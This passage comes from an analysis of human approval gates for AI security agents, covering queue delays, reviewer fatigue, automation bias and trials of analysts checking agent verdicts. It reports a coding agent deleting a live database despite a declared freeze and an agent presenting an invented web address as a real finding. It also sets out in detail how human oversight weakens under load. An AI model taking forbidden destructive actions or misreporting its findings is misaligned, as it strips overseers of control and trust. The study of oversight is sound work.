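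### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

Many security leaders think approval gates are already too slow for containment. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) reports on a conference where Google Cloud's chief operating officer said that attackers used to take more than ten minutes to move from the first machine to a second and now take less than thirty seconds. PayPal's security chief said the company had removed people from some responses where it had "100% certainty" about the threat. Vodafone's security chief added that companies already rely least on controls that depend on human behaviour.

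The basic argument is sound, because even a correct approval is useless if it arrives after the attacker has finished. But Google sells security products, and a few very fast attacks don't show how long most attacks take.

The security firm Blackpoint Cyber has built a product around this argument. Its agent watches Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts for signs of a takeover, such as a suspicious login or a new rule that hides incoming email. When its confidence is high enough, it suspends the account, forces a password reset, ends the attacker's sessions and logs its reasoning. It passes less certain cases to an analyst. Blackpoint's *The Clock Is Ticking* claims that the agent contains attacks in less than two minutes on average and in 21 seconds at best. If attackers do move on within thirty seconds, a response this fast would often still come too late to stop the first move, but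 it could limit what follows.

Blackpoint says it ran the agent alongside its analysts until the recommendations consistently matched their judgment. It doesn't publish an error rate, so a customer can't work out how many employees the agent will lock out by mistake. Its descriptions of the training data also differ. The blog post says "millions of protected accounts", while Blackpoint Cyber (2026), a press release from the same day, says nearly a million.

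Microsoft claims, based on data from customers' networks, that at least 99% of Defender's automatic containment actions are correct, and that the customer's security team can undo all of them. If 99% held for the payment server in the earlier example, the gate would save $460 per proposal and cost $733, so it would no longer be worthwhile. But Microsoft measured and classified the results itself. The figure also applies to specialised detectors that it tests before release, so we can't assume that a general-purpose agent investigating an unfamiliar network would be as accurate.

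Opponents of automatic containment point to the damage a wrong action can do before anyone reviews it. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions that declared a freeze on changes. The company recovered the data from a snapshot, which supports Ghanem's emphasis on reversibility. The incident is also a reason to be careful about calling an action reversible merely because the agent's own software has an undo button.

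How much damage is acceptable depends on how quickly someone can reverse the action. Let *U* be the harm that a wrong action does before a reviewer undoes it. If reviewers are equally accurate before and after the event, and wrongly undoing a containment costs as much as refusing it, acting first is better than a gate when

*p·c·U* < (1 − *p*)·(1 − *f*)·*D*

The left side is the temporary disruption that a gate would have prevented, and the right side is the delay the gate would have caused. With the earlier illustrative values, acting first is better if *U* is below about $9,300. Suspending one employee's account for twenty minutes should cost far less than that, which helps explain why vendors have started with identity attacks. Taking a payment server offline for twenty minutes could easily cost more.

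The other objection to automatic containment is that responsibility for mistakes is less clear. If software shuts down a system by mistake, the log doesn't name an analyst who approved it, and the customer, the vendor and the cloud provider can each blame another. *SecODD* examines each party's responsibility for the mistaken isolation during the data migration. In this hypothetical case, the human override was fast enough, the rollback worked and the evidence was complete, but the agent still acted outside its proper limits because the customer hadn't given it the migration schedule. The framework therefore assigns much of the responsibility to the customer, and some to the vendor for not testing how its detection would react to changes like a migration.

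Ghanem would make one named person responsible for deciding in advance which actions an agent may take alone, and reviewers would check a sample afterwards. That person has time to think, whereas an approval gate often puts responsibility on an analyst with forty seconds and a long queue. Ghanem also predicts, as a hypothesis for others to test, that when there are many proposals, checking a sample carefully will catch more mistakes than asking someone to approve every one. Whether this holds depends on how quickly a reviewer's attention declines as requests accumulate.

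## Counting the workload and the delay

In the payment-server calculation, delay made up about $428 of the gate's $668 cost per proposal, assuming each late approval does $500 of harm. The delay depends on how many requests the agent makes per hour, how long each review takes, how many analysts are on shift, and how much other work they have.

### The work analysts already have

Published figures mostly count alerts rather than approval requests, and they are rough. In *From Hype to ROI*, an economic model of using language models in security operations centers, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) found no standard benchmark for alert volume. The figures they collected range from a few hundred to well over ten thousand alerts a day.

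*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a report for the vendor Prophet Security, probably has the most useful recent survey because it gives a median as well as a mean. The survey covered 250 security leaders and practitioners. Their median organisation received about 100 alerts a day, but the largest organisations raised the mean to close to 1,000. On average, teams left 28% of their alerts uninvestigated.

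Other vendors publish much higher averages. Vectra AI (2026) surveyed 1,450 people and found an average of 2,992 alerts a day, down from 3,832 a year earlier, according to Techzine. The Ponemon Institute surveyed 649 practitioners for the vendor Crogl, according to BriefGlance's *AI Overload* (2026). Their average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to deal with them, and investigated 37%, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). A few very large organisations may also have raised these averages, and all three companies sell products to teams with too many alerts. *SherAgent* (2026) has data from a working SOC instead of a survey. That SOC gets thousands of raw alerts a day, and hundreds still need manual investigation after filtering.

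To estimate its workload in hours, a team needs to know how much work each alert takes. Kohgadai's respondents put a thorough investigation at 75 minutes on average, with a median near 45. But Casoria and colleagues point out that most industry figures measure elapsed time, which can include time when the analyst is doing something else. They assume 10 minutes of work for a low-severity alert, 30 for a medium one and 60 for a high one, based on their own experience and checked by senior practitioners. In their example, a large company gets 1,000 alerts a day, of which 208 need an analyst. Those 208 take about 69 hours of work, or nearly nine eight-hour shifts, not counting any time spent on an agent's approval requests.

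Few teams have that many people on duty. In the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), the most common team size was two to ten people, and 79% of SOCs ran around the clock. Keeping one seat filled all week takes 168 hours, or more than four full-time employees, so even a team of ten has only about two people working at any moment. They may already spend some of their time checking AI. Kohgadai found that 57% of teams that use AI require a person to review every verdict before closing the alert. At 100 alerts a day and ten minutes each, those reviews take nearly 17 hours of work a day.

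### One analyst, five requests an hour

The illustrative agent makes 60 proposals in a 12-hour day, or five an hour, which is a heavy load. Google Cloud's *Respond to alerts and cases* gives a typical limit of around ten investigations an hour for its own triage agent. An agent working at that limit would have to request approval in about half of its investigations to reach five proposals an hour.

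Suppose that each review takes ten minutes on average. One analyst is then busy for 50 minutes of every hour, or 83% of the time, which sounds manageable. But the mean time from request to decision is 60 minutes. The formula is

*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

where *λ* is the number of requests that arrive in an hour and *μ* is the number of reviews the analyst could finish in an hour of continuous work. Here *λ* is 5 and *μ* is 6, so *W* is 1/(6 − 5), or one hour.

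Requests wait because arrivals and review times are irregular. If a request arrived exactly every twelve minutes and each review took exactly ten, no request would wait. In practice, three may arrive close together, and an analyst with ten spare minutes an hour takes a long time to catch up. On average, *λ*/(*μ* − *λ*) = 5 requests are ahead of a new one, including the one under review. Reviewing those takes 50 minutes, and reviewing the new request takes another ten.

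| Arrangement | Time each analyst is busy | Mean time to a decision | Decisions that take over 29 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst, 5 requests an hour, 10 minutes each | 83% | 60 minutes | 62% |
| Two analysts sharing the queue | 42% | 12 minutes | 9% |
| One analyst, half as many requests | 42% | 17 minutes | 18% |
| One analyst, 2 minutes each | 17% | 2.4 minutes | Almost none |

The 29 minutes in the last column is the average time criminal intruders took in 2025 to move on from the first machine they entered, according to the security firm CrowdStrike. Badlani and Bansal (2026), in *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One*, use this figure to argue that slow decisions are now a bigger problem than the number of alerts. The 29 minutes begin at the break-in, so some of that time has already passed when the agent makes its request.

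Adding a second analyst leaves each analyst as busy as halving the requests would, but it cuts the delay further. When two analysts share one queue, a long review by one doesn't hold up the next request. If each had a separate queue with half the requests, the mean delay would be 17 minutes, the same as with one analyst and half the requests.

A second analyst could easily save more than they cost. Suppose the $500 of harm comes from an hour's delay, and harm grows in proportion to time. A twelve-minute decision then costs about $100, so the second analyst saves roughly $340 per proposal. Casoria and colleagues put the full cost of a second-tier analyst in the US at $78 an hour, which is about $16 per proposal at five proposals an hour. Real attacks don't do harm so steadily, but the saving is large enough that it would still exceed the cost even if the assumption were far off.

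### When the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which many reviews are short and a few are long, and that the analyst takes requests in order and does nothing else. *W* is a long-run average. If the analyst starts every shift with an empty queue, the average will be somewhat below 60 minutes, because the queue takes many hours to build up at this workload.

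The assumption about other work matters most. The analyst in the example has ten spare minutes an hour, and handling one medium-severity alert every three hours, at 30 minutes each, would use them all. The formula stops applying at that point, and the queue grows for as long as the load lasts.

Long reviews cause a less obvious problem. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, study people who check AI output, and use a standard formula that works for any distribution of review times:

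wait before the review starts = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*)/2 × *m*

Here *ρ* is the share of time the analyst is busy, *m* is the mean review time, and *v* measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). With exponential review times, *v* is 1 and the wait is 5 × 1 × 10 = 50 minutes, as before. If every review took exactly ten minutes, *v* would be 0 and the wait would fall to 25 minutes. Suppose instead that ten reviews out of eleven take five minutes, and the eleventh takes an hour because the analyst has to track down the server's owner. The mean is still ten minutes, but *v* is 2.5 and the average wait is nearly 88 minutes, which a team that records only its mean review time could not predict.

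Arrivals are also often less regular than the formula assumes. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), which forecasts surges in alerts from intrusion detectors, attributes the most serious failures to these surges rather than to typical volumes. Approval requests will probably bunch too, since one spreading attack can lead an agent to propose containing many machines at once. If ten requests arrive in the same minute and each takes ten minutes to review, a single analyst who starts immediately will need 100 minutes to finish them all.

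*SARC* (2026), a design for enforcing rules on AI agents, uses this delay to test whether human oversight is real. It calculates the expected wait for a given number of reviewers and compares it with the time in which someone could still undo the action with little loss. If nobody answers a request in time, the software refuses it. The worked example is a purchase order of €50,000 or more, with a limit of 600 seconds. The single analyst in the 60-minute queue would decide only about 15% of requests within that limit.

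Automatically refusing a request that times out makes sense for a purchase order, which the agent can usually submit again later, but refusing a containment action leaves the attacker inside the network. The more relevant deadline for containment is therefore how soon the attack will spread. If a team's approval queue is too slow, choosing what happens to requests that time out isn't enough to make the approval step safe.

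### Why a busy queue rewards skimming

When the analyst is busy almost all the time, small changes in review time have a large effect on the delay. If the analyst spends nine minutes on each request instead of ten, the mean time to a decision falls from 60 minutes to 36. If each review takes eleven minutes, for example because the analyst also checks who owns the server, the mean rises to 132 minutes. At twelve minutes, the analyst never catches up.

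Skimming each request in two minutes gives a mean response time of 2.4 minutes, which is shorter than hiring a second analyst would achieve. The queue calculation includes no penalty for wrong approvals, so a manager who judges analysts by response time will favour the one who reads requests least carefully.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that checking less can be a rational response to congestion. In their model, a reviewer who spends longer on a draft is less likely to miss an error, but each extra minute helps less than the one before. The penalty for that minute rises with the number of tasks waiting. As the queue grows, the model's best policy is to let more low-risk and medium-risk drafts through unchecked and to spend less time on the rest. They derived this result from equations and did not observe real reviewers.

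Their model also includes the time spent repairing missed errors, which often falls to the same team. Suppose that the skimming analyst misses every wrong proposal, and that each one takes an hour to repair. Since 10% of proposals are wrong, the average request now takes eight minutes of the analyst's time instead of two, and a few take more than an hour. The mean time to a decision rises from 2.4 minutes to about 50. This removes most of the advantage of skimming, though the delay is still slightly shorter than when a careful reviewer spends ten minutes on each request and misses nothing.

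If somebody outside the SOC does the repairs, the analyst gets the full benefit of skimming and another team pays for it.

### Faster containment of fewer attacks

Canale's test of automatic containment also measured how much time software saves when it takes over some of these decisions. Canale compared three ways of responding to the alerts from the run in which the detection software found 39 of 73 attacks.

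When a person reviewed every alert, the company contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. Under automatic containment, the software immediately isolated the target if the language model labelled an alert malicious with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. It closed alerts the model labelled benign and sent the rest to an analyst. Automatic containment stopped only 17 attacks, but in a median of 8.9 minutes and with six reviews a day. Two of its 16 daily actions were mistakes, such as isolating an engineer who was dealing with an incident.

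A stricter version, which required a confidence of 0.95, took 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them wrongful. It took about 1.3 fewer correct actions and 0.7 fewer wrongful ones a day than the looser version, so the model's stated confidence was a weak guide to which actions were mistakes.

Automation was faster because it didn't wait for an analyst. It contained fewer attacks mainly because the model could close every alert for an attack, as it had in Canale's triage tests. Neither the software nor an analyst would then respond to that attack.

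The two medians cover different sets of attacks, and the 17 probably include more of the obvious ones. The 28.7-minute figure also depends heavily on the assumption that review delays don't grow with the queue, because Canale drew each delay at random from a distribution based on working hours. At ten minutes each, 76 reviews a day would take nearly 13 hours, while six would take one hour.

A team could let the software contain the attacks it is confident about and send every other alert to a person. Canale didn't simulate this. If each of the 16 daily actions dealt with one alert, analysts would still have about 60 of the 76 alerts to review. The software saved most of the work by closing alerts, which is also how it missed attacks.

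### When more requests mean less safety

The queue formula treats the fiftieth review of the day as just as reliable as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, replaces this assumption with a reviewer who gets tired. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at review number *ℓ* is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

The reviewer catches everything for the first *C* reviews, where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. After that, reliability falls by 0.02 with each review, to a minimum of 0.2. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 1 at the 25th review, 0.5 at the 50th, and 0.2 from the 65th onwards.

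Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying software. Most were difficult cases, and Turan labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. A guard program gave each action a risk score, sent those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer and let the rest run. Turan tried different thresholds and measured the share of dangerous actions that got through because either the guard or the reviewer missed them.

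| Reviewer's capacity (*C*) | Safest share to send | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the guard sends all 125 actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the reviewer handles the last 61 at the lowest reliability and misses four out of five dangerous ones among them. If the guard sends only 80, the reviewer handles 16 at that reliability. Any dangerous action among the other 45 runs unreviewed, but fewer dangerous actions run overall because the reviews are better.

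Sending fewer actions to the reviewer helps only because the guard can identify, at least roughly, which ones are safe. If it chose at random, sending fewer would make things worse on average, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five.

The same trade-off applies to the 60 proposals a day, six of which are wrong. If the wrong proposals are spread evenly through the day, Turan's reviewer, with a capacity of 25, would catch about 4.7 of the six. If a filter let the 30 safest-looking proposals run without review, the reviewer would catch 99% of the wrong ones among the other 30. The total caught would improve only if the filter let through no more than about one of the six wrong proposals, whereas a random choice would let through three on average. A good filter would also cut the mean time to a decision from 60 minutes to 17, so a team might accept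 a slightly worse one for the speed.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The result that more requests can reduce safety follows from that assumption and the guard's risk scores, so it is not evidence of how real reviewers behave. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, which Turan acknowledges is unrealistic. The formula counts reviews but ignores time, so sixty reviews in an hour are as tiring as sixty in a day, and breaks don't help. Only measurements of people at work can show where their scrutiny starts to decline, how fast it falls and whether it recovers.

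The delay alone would still be a good reason to limit each reviewer's load, and an attacker who can trigger many requests could also exploit an overloaded queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting such a limit for each reviewer, risk tier and period. The organisation would track how long requests have been waiting, how many approvals each reviewer gives in an hour and how long they spend on each. Above the limit, it would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

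The queue formula gives a starting figure of two requests an hour for one analyst, if reviews take ten minutes and the target mean time to a decision is 15 minutes. The analyst is then free two-thirds of the time, but only for work they can drop as soon as a request arrives.

Slowing an agent down is a poor option during an attack because it also delays containment requests. A team that can't add reviewers can still review urgent requests first. If one of the five requests each hour is urgent and goes to the front of the queue, without interrupting the review in progress, its mean time to a decision falls to 20 minutes, while the mean for the other four rises to 70. The overall mean is still 60 minutes, so the change helps only if the team can recognise the urgent request before anyone has reviewed it.

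## How carefully reviewers check

Real reviewers miss many dangerous actions even when they are fresh, unlike the reviewer in Turan's fatigue model, who starts out catching every one. The closest evidence for an approval gate comes from security analysts who judged emails with an AI agent's help. Experiments with programmers and doctors also show how people respond when a machine is wrong, but some of these jobs are very different from approving containment.

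### Judging emails with an agent's help

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI agent that sorts emails reported as phishing. Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent. The study had 167 security analysts from outside the company each judge 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. For each email, they could open a folder with a screenshot, the raw text, the links and any attachments. They then chose "malicious" or "not malicious" and couldn't go back.

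Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The 56 aided analysts saw the agent's verdict on every email and could open a short explanation. The 52 unaided analysts had no AI and got the emails in random order. The other 59 got the emails in the same order as the aided group, with those the agent had judged malicious first, but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

The agent had judged all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so Bono invented mistakes by reversing some verdicts and writing explanations to match. For instance, an attack that impersonated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's queue contained one attack that the agent wrongly called harmless and one harmless email that it wrongly called malicious. The other 23 verdicts were right. The agent's accuracy was therefore 80% for "malicious" verdicts and 95% for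 "harmless" ones, and the instructions gave the aided analysts these rates.

Pay ranged from $35 for an honest attempt to $85 for the top tenth, based on speed and accuracy combined. Recognising an attack earned four points and recognising a harmless email earned one, since a missed attack usually does more harm than a false alarm.

| Agent's verdict | The email was really | Aided analysts who gave the same verdict | Unaided analysts who gave the same verdict |
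|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | An attack | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | An attack | 46% | 17% |

The unaided analysts never saw the agent's verdicts, so the last column shows how often people reach the same answer by themselves.

When the agent wrongly called an attack harmless, aided analysts missed it 46% of the time and unaided analysts 17%. Each person saw only one such email, but the 29-point gap is too large to attribute to chance, with a rough 95% interval of 12 to 46 points. The aided group always saw this email after the first five, while the unaided group could see it at any point, so tiredness may explain a little of the difference. Most of it is probably automation bias. Both groups had the same evidence in the folder, apart from the agent's explanation.

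Microsoft's product closes the emails that its agent judges harmless. Bono recommends this because analysts who see those verdicts mostly agree with them anyway. Closing these emails saves a lot of work but misses the 54% of mislabelled attacks that aided analysts caught. If the agent recognises 80% of attacks, then based on the figures in the table, aided analysts would find about 81% of attacks by reviewing everything and 70% by reviewing only the "malicious" verdicts.

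### Whether the analysts rubber-stamped

A containment request is more like a "malicious" verdict, because the agent is saying that something is an attack and asking a person to agree. Bono concludes that the analysts did not rubber-stamp these verdicts, for two reasons. Aided analysts accepted the agent's wrong accusations 54% of the time, which is not significantly more than the 48% of unaided analysts who made the same mistake without help. They also spent 53% longer on malicious emails, about 2.8 minutes each instead of 1.9. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they fit its totals for the whole queue only if they are minutes.)

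The first reason is weak because each analyst saw only one wrong accusation. The 6-point gap has a rough 95% interval of −13 to +25 points, so the effect could be nearly as large as the one for "harmless" verdicts. The timing is also hard to interpret because aided analysts saw most of the malicious emails among their first five, when they were still learning the task, while unaided analysts saw them throughout. The third group saw the emails in the same order as the aided group but without verdicts. Its times could show whether the order or the agent made the difference, but Bono doesn't report them.

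The analysts seem to have read the emails. The aided group averaged about 50 minutes on 25 emails, far longer than it takes to click through a list of verdicts, but still missed about half of the wrong accusations. Unaided analysts, who had no verdict to defer to, did about as badly, so part of the problem was that the emails were hard to judge. Telling reviewers to pay more attention won't help much if the evidence they have isn't enough to decide.

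If we treat each "malicious" verdict as a request for approval, the aided analysts had a catch rate of 46% and a false rejection rate of 12%, compared with 52% and 18% for unaided analysts. The gap between the two rates is 34 points in both groups, which suggests that the agent's verdict made people more willing to call an email malicious but no better or worse at telling attacks from harmless emails.

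The payment-server example also assumed a catch rate of 46%, but a false rejection rate of only 5%. If that rate were 12%, the approval gate would break even when a mistake costs about $20,700, instead of $14,500.

Some features of the trial probably lowered the catch rate. Bono used only five harmless emails for the wrong accusations, and these were harder than average. Unaided analysts misjudged 48% of them, compared with 35% of the other harmless emails. The scoring also favoured agreement. A correct answer earned four points for an attack and one for a harmless email, so analysts would maximise their expected score by answering "malicious" whenever the chance of an attack was above 20%. An analyst who knew that the agent's accusations were right 80% of the time would need strong evidence to disagree. An analyst who will be blamed for taking a payment server offline has more reason to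 look for that evidence.

The analysts also only labelled emails, whereas someone approving a containment action must judge whether the action fits the threat. If an email is malicious but nobody opened it, for example, disabling the recipient's account would be a mistake.

### Approving by habit

Coding agents ask for approval much more often than security agents do, because many of them request permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how carefully people answer these requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with its coding agent in a practice environment. The testers knew that they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command,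 which had no effect if approved.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Even the early figure is below the 20% that Turan assumed for an exhausted reviewer.

Approval fatigue may not be the only explanation for the decline. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous request appeared. People who approve everything quickly get through more requests, so the testers who reached a fiftieth request may have been less careful from the start.

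In ordinary use, people approved 97% of these permission requests. Nearly all the commands may have been safe, so this rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people checked. But users rejected 39% of the same agent's plans, so they don't accept whatever it offers. A plan describes in words what the agent intends to do, and users often have an opinion about that. They may reject a plan because they want a different feature, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch unsafe actions.

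Some users avoid approval requests. About half of the users who ran the agent from a command line had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The company therefore had a commercial reason to show that people check badly, but independent research supports the general picture. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them.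 In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking. All 290 reports describe problems, so they can't show how often a careful user prevented one.

Using 13.6% as the catch rate for a SOC would be a mistake. The testers had no real systems to protect and would never work with the code again, while an analyst who isolates the wrong server has to explain it to the people who depend on it. Testers may also answer dozens of requests in a session, compared with five an hour in the illustrative SOC. But the testers' task was easier in one respect, because they could recognise the dangerous command from its text alone. A request to isolate a healthy server looks exactly like a request to isolate an infected one, so the analyst needs other evidence to tell them apart.

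*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that gave 36 programmers more time and a warning that mistakes could get through. Each programmer completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions.

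The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An analyst who reports confidence in an approval may therefore have no better grounds for it than one who has doubts. Time spent was more informative than confidence. Programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though the repair itself must account for some of the extra time.

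Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Programmers also fixed 51% of hidden defects in the second half of the experiment, up from 28% in the first, after Dissanayake and colleagues had shown them their first-half results. The improvement probably came from a mixture of feedback and practice.

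### Overruling the AI in a working SOC

Analysts in one real SOC were much more willing to disagree with an AI. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork at a university, where two doctoral students joined the SOC as first-tier analysts and built an agent to help with the work. The agent reads an alert, searches the logs, looks up addresses and drafts a report that ends with a verdict and a recommendation. It can't change anything on the network.

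The students first used the agent themselves, then offered it to experienced colleagues for the last four months. Six analysts used it on the 108 alerts in the study. They kept at least part of the agent's text in 98 of their final reports (91%), but kept its verdict in only 72 (67%). In 34 reports, they deleted its recommended action and took no action.

| Agent's verdict | Alerts | Analyst kept the verdict | Analyst deleted the recommended action |
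|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | No action to delete |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 10 |

The analysts often had context that the agent lacked. They closed 26 of its 40 "uncertain" alerts as harmless, and 15 of those were about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. On a company network this could give an intruder a way in, but university students set up such connections all the time.

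In seven cases the agent classified the activity as malicious and the analyst judged it harmless. One was a clear mistake by the agent. The alert included a link to a known piece of malware as background reading, and the agent reported the malware as if it had found it on the computer. Banstola and colleagues regard the other six as judgment calls. In four of them the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the classification made little difference. Another analyst discovered that the agent had invented a suspicious web address, but only by asking where the address had come from, because the draft presented it like a real finding.

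These analysts clearly weren't approving whatever the agent wrote. But nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts, so we can't tell from the study what share of the agent's mistakes they caught. The disagreements also went mostly one way. Analysts never added an action or chose a stronger one than the agent had recommended, and they accepted all 38 of its "harmless" verdicts. Most of those verdicts were probably right, since most alerts are harmless. But a team that simply tended to close alerts would have produced much the same record, and Bono's analysts were also least critical when the agent's verdict was "harmless".

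The conditions favoured careful work. Analysts chose which alerts to give the agent, and only people with at least six months in the SOC could use it. They signed the final report themselves, and no action followed unless they took one. At an approval gate, by contrast, the agent has the action ready and one click carries it out.

Banstola and colleagues suggest that some of the caution came from analysts using an experimental tool at their own risk, and that trust might change if management officially adopted it. By the end, one analyst was relying on it heavily, saying, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

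### Deferring to a machine that is usually right

Researchers who study people and automation distinguish complacency from automation bias. Complacency means monitoring a system less closely because it has been reliable, so a complacent analyst doesn't look for contrary evidence. An analyst with automation bias may see that evidence and still accept the system's output. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that both affect experts as well as beginners. Training alone did not prevent the errors that follow from automation bias.

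Medicine has the most experiments, because doctors have worked with decision-support software for decades. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from such software made a wrong judgment 26% more likely. A doctor who would have been wrong 20% of the time would then be wrong about 25% of the time. The effect was much larger in Bono's trial, where a wrong "harmless" verdict made analysts more than twice as likely to miss the attack.

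Other medical results are much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

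Deferring to a machine can be sensible. An analyst in Bono's trial who copied every verdict without opening an email would have been right 23 times out of 25 (92%). Based on the published rates, aided analysts averaged about 83% and unaided ones about 68%. Copying would also have been by far the fastest method, so the analyst would probably have earned one of the larger payments despite catching none of the agent's mistakes.

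### Why rare mistakes are harder to catch

People also miss rare things more often than common ones, even when no machine is advising them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. The students knew the proportion in advance, so surprise doesn't explain the misses.

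According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people looking for rare targets decide sooner that nothing is there, look at fewer objects, and need more evidence before they report a target. They raise fewer false alarms but also find a smaller share of the targets. At an approval gate, reviewers would catch a smaller share of wrong proposals, and mistakenly reject a smaller share of correct ones, as wrong proposals became rarer.

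Reviewers have some reason to approve a proposal despite a vague suspicion. If only one proposal in a hundred is wrong, the suspicion is probably mistaken. But this habit becomes harmful when approving a wrong proposal does far more damage than refusing a correct one.

The effect also appears in email security. In one simulation of office work, participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. This task is closer to a SOC analyst's work than examining blood cells is, although participants were looking for attacks rather than an agent's mistakes.

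An approval gate could become less useful as the agent improves. Suppose the share of wrong proposals falls from 10% to 2%, and the reviewer's catch rate drops from 46% to 20% because mistakes are rarer. Both catch rates are illustrative. In every hundred proposals, the number of wrong actions that get through falls from 5.4 to 1.6, so the company is safer. But the reviewer stops only 0.4 mistakes instead of 4.6, while correct actions wait just as long for approval.

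Most attempts to reduce the effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports experiments that tested seven changes, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. People found more of the rare targets only when the experiment mixed in short bursts where targets were common and people got feedback on their answers. This change also produced more false alarms.

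Epping and colleagues found something similar on a working platform where people label medical images. One in five of the images that needed labels showed a cancerous cell. The platform mixed in practice images with known answers and told people whether they were right. People missed fewer cancerous cells in the images that needed labels when half of the practice images showed cancer than when one in five did.

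Rewards can help too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, though a target's rarity still had more influence than its reward. At a containment gate, the rare target is usually a wrong proposal. A team that praises analysts for stopping attacks, but never for refusing a bad isolation, is rewarding them only for finding the common target.

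Adding reviewers helps only under the right voting rule. When 10% of the blood cells were cancerous, a majority vote increased the share of cancerous cells missed, because each student was more likely than not to miss one. *SecODD* requires two people to approve the riskiest actions, so either of them can stop a mistake. If two reviewers each miss 51% of wrong proposals, and their misses are unrelated, only 26% will get past both. Together they would also wrongly reject about 10% of correct proposals, up from 5% for one reviewer. In practice, two analysts with the same training and the same evidence will tend to miss the same proposals, so the second will catch fewer additional mistakes than this calculation suggests.

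### Experts doing their own work

Many of the worst results come from people who had little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared experiments with conflicting results on automation bias. Five that found the bias gave unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, to crowd workers, who earn money by finishing small online tasks quickly. Two others tested people with relevant training on tasks outside their work. The evidence of bias was much weaker in three experiments where experts did something close to their own job, and four more with experts on suitable tasks didn't find it.

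This comparison can't separate expertise from motivation, because the experts usually had more of both. The tasks also differed in difficulty. But the pattern fits the university SOC, where experienced analysts handled their own alerts and often overruled the agent.

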